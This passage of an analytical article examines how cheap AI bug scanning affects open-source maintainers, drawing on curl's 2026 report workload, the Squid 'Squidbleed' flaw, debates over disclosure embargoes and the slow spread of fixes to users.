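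Ptacek's forecast holds up well at curl on how easy real flaws would be to find, but less well on how serious they would be. However, the forecast is hard to test on curl, because people have examined its code for decades and Ptacek expected the greatest damage in software that experts had never bothered with, such as the programs inside routers and printers.

### What one confirmed vulnerability costs

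Scanning is cheap. Rogers told Bressers that about $200 a month would cover 25 repositories (code collections), or about $8 each. If a scan of one repository finds 200 bugs, as his scan of Squid did, each bug costs about 4 cents. A user with one repository would pay the full $200, or about a dollar per bug. Rogers warned in his first review that prices would probably rise, but even at ten times the price, scanning would cost much less than a person's time.

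In a talk that October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. A scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, a security engineer's time to review them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes.

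Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios for *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that reports become a burden if each takes an open-source maintainer two to eight hours. He was describing a possibility and had not measured it, so the results below are only an illustration. The hours spent per confirmed vulnerability equal the hours per report divided by the share of reports that are confirmed.

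| Confirmed rate | Reports per vulnerability | At 2 hours per report | At 8 hours per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slop period, one in 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 | 40 to 60 hours | 160 to 240 hours |
| Spring 2026, about 15.5% | 6.5 | 13 hours | 52 hours |
| OSS Scanner, 5 in 45 | 9 | 18 hours | 72 hours |

If every report takes the same time to check, the end of the slop cut the checking time per vulnerability by more than two-thirds. But Stenberg gives a range of "hours to days per issue" in his slides and notes that better reports take longer. If a slop report took two hours and a good one takes eight, the time per vulnerability went from between 40 and 60 hours to 52, which isn't a clear saving. The table also counts all the checking time towards vulnerabilities and gives no value to ordinary bugs. If every real problem counts, the OSS Scanner findings took only about two to nine hours each.

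Before AI, most of the effort went into finding the bug. Trail of Bits' *cURL Security Assessment* (2022) records five and a half engineer-weeks of work on curl, plus five days from other staff, or about 260 hours. According to Stenberg's *The 2022 curl security audit* (2022), the work led to two CVEs, so each took about 130 hours to find. A Trail of Bits engineer found one in a week in June 2026. Two audits are too few to establish a trend, and neither figure includes the time curl's maintainers spent on the results.

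Maintainers can end up doing more work even as the hours spent per vulnerability fall. Their total work is the number of reports multiplied by the time each one takes, regardless of how many are confirmed. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a year, spends five hours on each and confirms one in 25. It spends 500 hours and finds four vulnerabilities, at 125 hours each. If the number of reports then triples and the confirmed rate rises to 15.5%, it spends 1,500 hours and finds about 46 vulnerabilities, at roughly 32 hours each.

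Curl can receive far more reports than that. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 that he had set aside a Saturday that month to catch up on vulnerability reports, and that about ten new ones arrived each day over that weekend and the days that followed. At two to eight hours each, one day's reports would take 20 to 80 hours to check.

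## What cheap bug finding does to maintainers, defenders and attackers

Worried about this workload, Bressers asked Rogers in 2025 what a volunteer with an hour a week for a project should do with 60 bug reports. Rogers described his audit of Squid three or four years earlier, when he had read its code, fuzzed it, and sent its developers about 50 issues at once. They thanked him but said they had no time, money or staff to fix anything. He offered patches and worked through the list with them, which took two and a half years.

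Rogers saw no reason to hurry, because the bugs were old and the alternative was that nobody would fix them. He also suggested that scanner companies advertise by giving open-source projects free access. Projects could then see the results themselves instead of receiving them all from a stranger. He called the wider problem unsolved and doubted that anyone would solve it, because so much depends on how well each reporter understands the project.

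His advice fits one researcher with one list of findings. By 2026 curl was receiving reports from many people who did not know about one another, and even if each had been patient, the combined number could still have been too many to handle.

### curl's workload in 2026

In *The pressure*, published on May 26, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were arriving four to five times as often as in 2024 and twice as often as in 2025, or more than one a day. For each valid report, he had to write a patch, work out when the bug had entered the code, write an advisory and discuss it all with the reporter and the security team. This took up almost all his days. His wife had said for the first time that she was concerned about his hours, and he was worried about his teammates.

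The maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports. Within days they felt relieved, and they went back to features and documentation they had neglected. Paying customers kept their support during the break, but no other company bought a contract for the same cover. Stenberg said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But it did not solve the problem, and by October he said all the key maintainers were strained and overloaded.

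curl also tested Rogers's idea of free scanner access, through Anthropic's OSS Scanner. The maintainers at least had some control over the timing. When the 45 findings arrived in November, Stenberg filed them over several days to soften the impact on the team. But 41 of them described real problems, and 11 were still waiting for a fix when he wrote about them. He thought that other people would probably have reported the same flaws anyway. Free access can't keep outsiders' reports away, because results vary between scanners and from run to run.

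Other projects have similar trouble. Maintainers of Vim, Node.js and glibc, the C library that most Linux programs depend on, backed up Stenberg's account in a discussion that Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* covered. At the Linux kernel, much of the extra work comes from duplicates. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, wrote that up to three reports of the same bug arrived within two days (Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*). Reporters can't see what others have sent to the kernel's private security list. Maintainers therefore spend their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

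### curl's public-reporting rule

Since October 26, 2026, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker on GitHub. Only high and critical ones are still reported privately on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure can still use HackerOne, where the maintainers will judge the severity and send minor cases to GitHub. Over the last few years, the maintainers could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

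Stenberg called the change a way for the project to survive. He does not expect it to reduce the work each report takes, but hopes to share that work among more people. Anyone can now comment on whether a flaw matters, propose a fix or check someone else's. He particularly wants more people to check fixes before a release. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, researchers feed the fixes to their AI tools and look for similar mistakes that the maintainers missed. Companies and volunteers who package curl for operating systems can also follow the fixes earlier.

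The maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But the CVE programme has an appeals process, so someone else could issue an entry for a genuine vulnerability that they had dismissed.

Stenberg concedes that the rule gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. The flaw is public from the day someone reports it, but users get the fix in the next release, which can be several weeks later. He accepts this for flaws that are "not terrible". He is less worried that someone will post a serious flaw in public by mistake, since reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity.

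That last point is convincing for curl, where reporters have usually exaggerated. The larger risk is that the maintainers underrate a flaw or an attacker combines two minor ones.

### Whether old bugs can wait

In arguing for patience, Rogers assumed that a bug unnoticed for years would probably stay unnoticed a little longer. A flaw in Squid shows how AI tools weaken that assumption. The flaw dates from January 1997, so it was already there when Rogers audited the program. Lam (2026), in *Squidbleed (CVE-2026-47729)*, traces it to a change that helped Squid read file listings from NetWare, an operating system for office servers.

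NetWare put extra spaces before each filename, so Squid skips spaces until it reaches something else. It recognises spaces with strchr, a standard C function that checks whether a character appears in a given list. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte, and strchr treats that zero as part of the list. If a line has no filename, Squid therefore treats the end of the text as another space and reads on into the memory beyond it. It then copies what is there and displays it as a filename. That memory may contain part of another user's web request, including a password.

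Lam, who works at the security company Calif, found the flaw by asking Mythos to investigate Squid's handling of FTP. AISLE had reported it six weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 4 | Pavel Kohout of AISLE reports the flaw |
| April 17 | Lam reports it, and a fix is posted the same day |
| April 19 | The fix enters Squid's development version |
| May 7 | Youssef Awad reports it |
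| May 17 | The fix enters the version 7 branch |
| June 8 | Squid 7.6 is released with the fix |

After 29 years, three people reported the same flaw within about nine weeks, all before users could install a release that fixed it. The third report is weaker evidence of rediscovery than the second, because the fix was already public by then. Lam's report, the second, shows that another researcher could find the flaw while the first report was still pending. An attacker with similar tools might have found it too.

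The danger was limited, though. An attacker needed access to the proxy and control of an FTP server that the proxy could reach, and encryption protected most web traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-47729* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. Rogers's patience still makes sense for harmless bugs, like most of those he reported to curl, but the age of an exploitable flaw is no longer much reassurance.

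### The dispute over embargoes

An embargo depends on a similar assumption, that nobody else will find the flaw before the fix is ready. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for several large projects, started a long discussion of this on a security mailing list with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found by AI, which would leave little point in an embargo.

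Tarreau replied that he already worked this way. He fixes the flaw, removes unnecessary details from the note accompanying the change, and publishes a release. He argued that embargoes now harm security because they leave users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He also said that restricting access to the best models would not help much, since a determined attacker can run a small model several times and the larger ones "just find faster".

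Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wanted a rule that any security bug found with AI be treated as public. Tarreau thought the reasoning was "only 99.9% true", because luck and the user's skill still matter, and someone who put unusual work into guiding a model might find something others would not. The kernel's documentation now tells bug reporters to treat AI-found vulnerabilities as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers.

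A case from May supports Torvalds and Tarreau. Hyunwoo Kim had found Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel, and agreed on a five-day embargo with companies and projects that distribute Linux. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that other people who had independently found the flaw broke the embargo within hours. According to jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), the embargo also failed because so many companies ship the kernel that they could never have fully coordinated a release.

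The main argument for embargoes is that they let maintainers work at their own pace without showing attackers a flaw to exploit. ROI AI, a company that joined the discussion, made this case and called public reporting absurd. Jacob Bachmeyer answered that secrecy takes effort and can delay the patch. That effort is wasted if an attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime. Bachmeyer also suspected that ROI AI's messages were machine-written marketing, but that would not make its argument about attackers wrong.

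Much of this disagreement is about how likely rediscovery is and how long a flaw must stay secret. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each day of independently finding a given flaw. The chance is about 5% over five days, but about 60% over 90 days, the longest embargo Stanley's projects allow. Nobody in the discussion had a measured rate, and it must vary widely between flaws. But faster rediscovery is a stronger argument against long embargoes than against short ones.

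Yves-Alexis Perez, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, told Tarreau that quiet fixes also hide security repairs from the people who package software for users. Debian can't examine every change in every project, and without a warning it misses some of these repairs. The Decoder describes a case in which AI took 30 minutes to turn a patch into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack, when experienced specialists used to need days. A vague note therefore offers less protection than it once did, and may mislead defenders more than attackers.

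curl's new rule avoids this problem for minor flaws by labelling them openly, and the project still uses embargoes for serious ones. It kept the details of the HTTP/2 flaw secret for the 29 days between the report and the October release, and planned to warn operating-system distributors and its paying customers in advance. Stenberg has mentioned no leak. One success does not prove that the secret was safe, but it is a reason not to abandon embargoes altogether.

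### Whether defenders can run out of bugs to fix

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in its post "The zero-days are numbered" that defects are finite and that defenders can find them all. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix exists. PentesterLab endorsed the post in *AI, AI, AI and ... AI... AGAIN!* (2026). In March, PentesterLab had argued that people who saw AI bug finding purely as an upgrade for attackers were missing its value to defenders (PentesterLab). The security researcher Joshua Saxe disagrees with Mozilla, arguing that discovery tools available to both sides favour attackers.

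*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how both could be right at different times. Until now, finding vulnerabilities took so much labour that attackers and defenders each found only a few of the many that existed. If an attacker's discoveries are a random sample of a program's flaws, fixing 1% of the flaws will block only about 1% of those discoveries, while fixing 90% will block about 90%. The essay therefore predicts that defenders will benefit in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which fixes reach users slowly.

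Curl does not yet appear to be running out of vulnerabilities to find. In April 2026 Stenberg expected the project to publish close to 50 that year. By November it had confirmed 81, about a third of all those in its history. Some of this increase helps defenders, because curl has fixed flaws that had been in its code for many years. But the maintainers merge about ten changes a day, and Stenberg acknowledges that new features and bug fixes keep adding flaws. Mozilla's argument holds only if defenders find flaws faster than developers create them.

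The severity of the flaws is more encouraging. Until September, every vulnerability reported since the high-severity one of October 2023 was low or medium. Then Anthropic reported the HTTP/2 flaw, after several AI systems had searched the same code over the course of a year. This was a success for defenders, since curl learned of the flaw from someone who wanted it fixed. It also means a clean result from several good scanners does not prove that nothing serious remains.

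Better scanners won't remove the cause of most of these flaws. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents errors such as use-after-free, would most likely have avoided only 14 of the 81, because the other 67 were different kinds of mistakes.

### Rogers on the arms race

Rogers sounded much less patient in May 2026, when he was working for AISLE. In *GitHub Got Hacked. The AI Security Arms Race is Here*, Rogers (2026) responded to a break-in at GitHub by a group called TeamPCP, which was offering access to 3,800 of the company's internal code repositories for $50,000. He expected criminals to search that code with AI and wrote that GitHub had "accidentally become an open source company". He added that attackers were already turning newly published critical vulnerabilities into working exploits within hours, so the speed at which defenders fixed them mattered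 most.

He did not quite reverse his position, because in 2025 he was talking about old, unpublished bugs in a volunteer project, and in 2026 about stolen code and published vulnerabilities. But his earlier advice makes less sense if, as he later argued, anyone with a language model can find the flaws. The article gives no example of criminals using AI on the stolen GitHub code. His warning may be right, but it also advertises AISLE. The article ends with an invitation to contact the company, whose customers, he wrote, fix vulnerabilities in four days on average.

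His point about speed has some support. A team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw, in late April 2026, and The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were using it within days to hijack servers. But this isn't evidence that the attackers were using AI to discover new flaws, because Xint Code had already found this one.

### Exploiting a flaw and installing the fix

A flaw only helps attackers if they can exploit it on a real machine. Anthropic supplied a complete test environment for reproducing the HTTP/2 flaw in curl. Outside that environment, an attacker would need to know what kind of processor the victim's copy of curl was running on. The memory layout an attack needs also differs between Linux distributions and between programs that use libcurl. Stenberg rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical because an attack had to meet so many conditions.

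Other flaws are much easier to exploit. According to The Decoder, Xint Code found the Copy Fail flaw in a one-hour AI scan, and a 732-byte script could use it to take full control of a machine running almost any Linux distribution released since 2017. In a count of discovered vulnerabilities, Copy Fail and a minor curl flaw would each add one to the total, although only Copy Fail gave attackers a simple, widely usable exploit.

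Exploits also seem to remain valuable. In July, Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE asked why people were paying more for them than ever if discovery had become cheap. One possible reason is that building a reliable exploit takes much more work than finding the flaw. Another is that defenders are fixing the easy flaws, so working exploits are scarcer. AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, so it has an interest in the question.

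Defenders have another problem that attackers don't, because a fix protects only the people who install it. Stenberg described a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company that had found an outdated copy of libcurl on a Windows computer and asked him to update it. He couldn't, because thousands of Windows programs use libcurl, many install their own copy, and replacing one with the wrong version will most likely crash the program. Only whoever built that copy can safely update it, so the company first had to find out which program it belonged to.

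AISLE's four-day average does not help much in a case like that. Even if a project fixes its code the day a report arrives, users can remain exposed for years because the fix has to pass through other companies' products. On a flight, Lam found Squid running the passengers' internet connection. The version was nearly ten years old and had the 1997 flaw.
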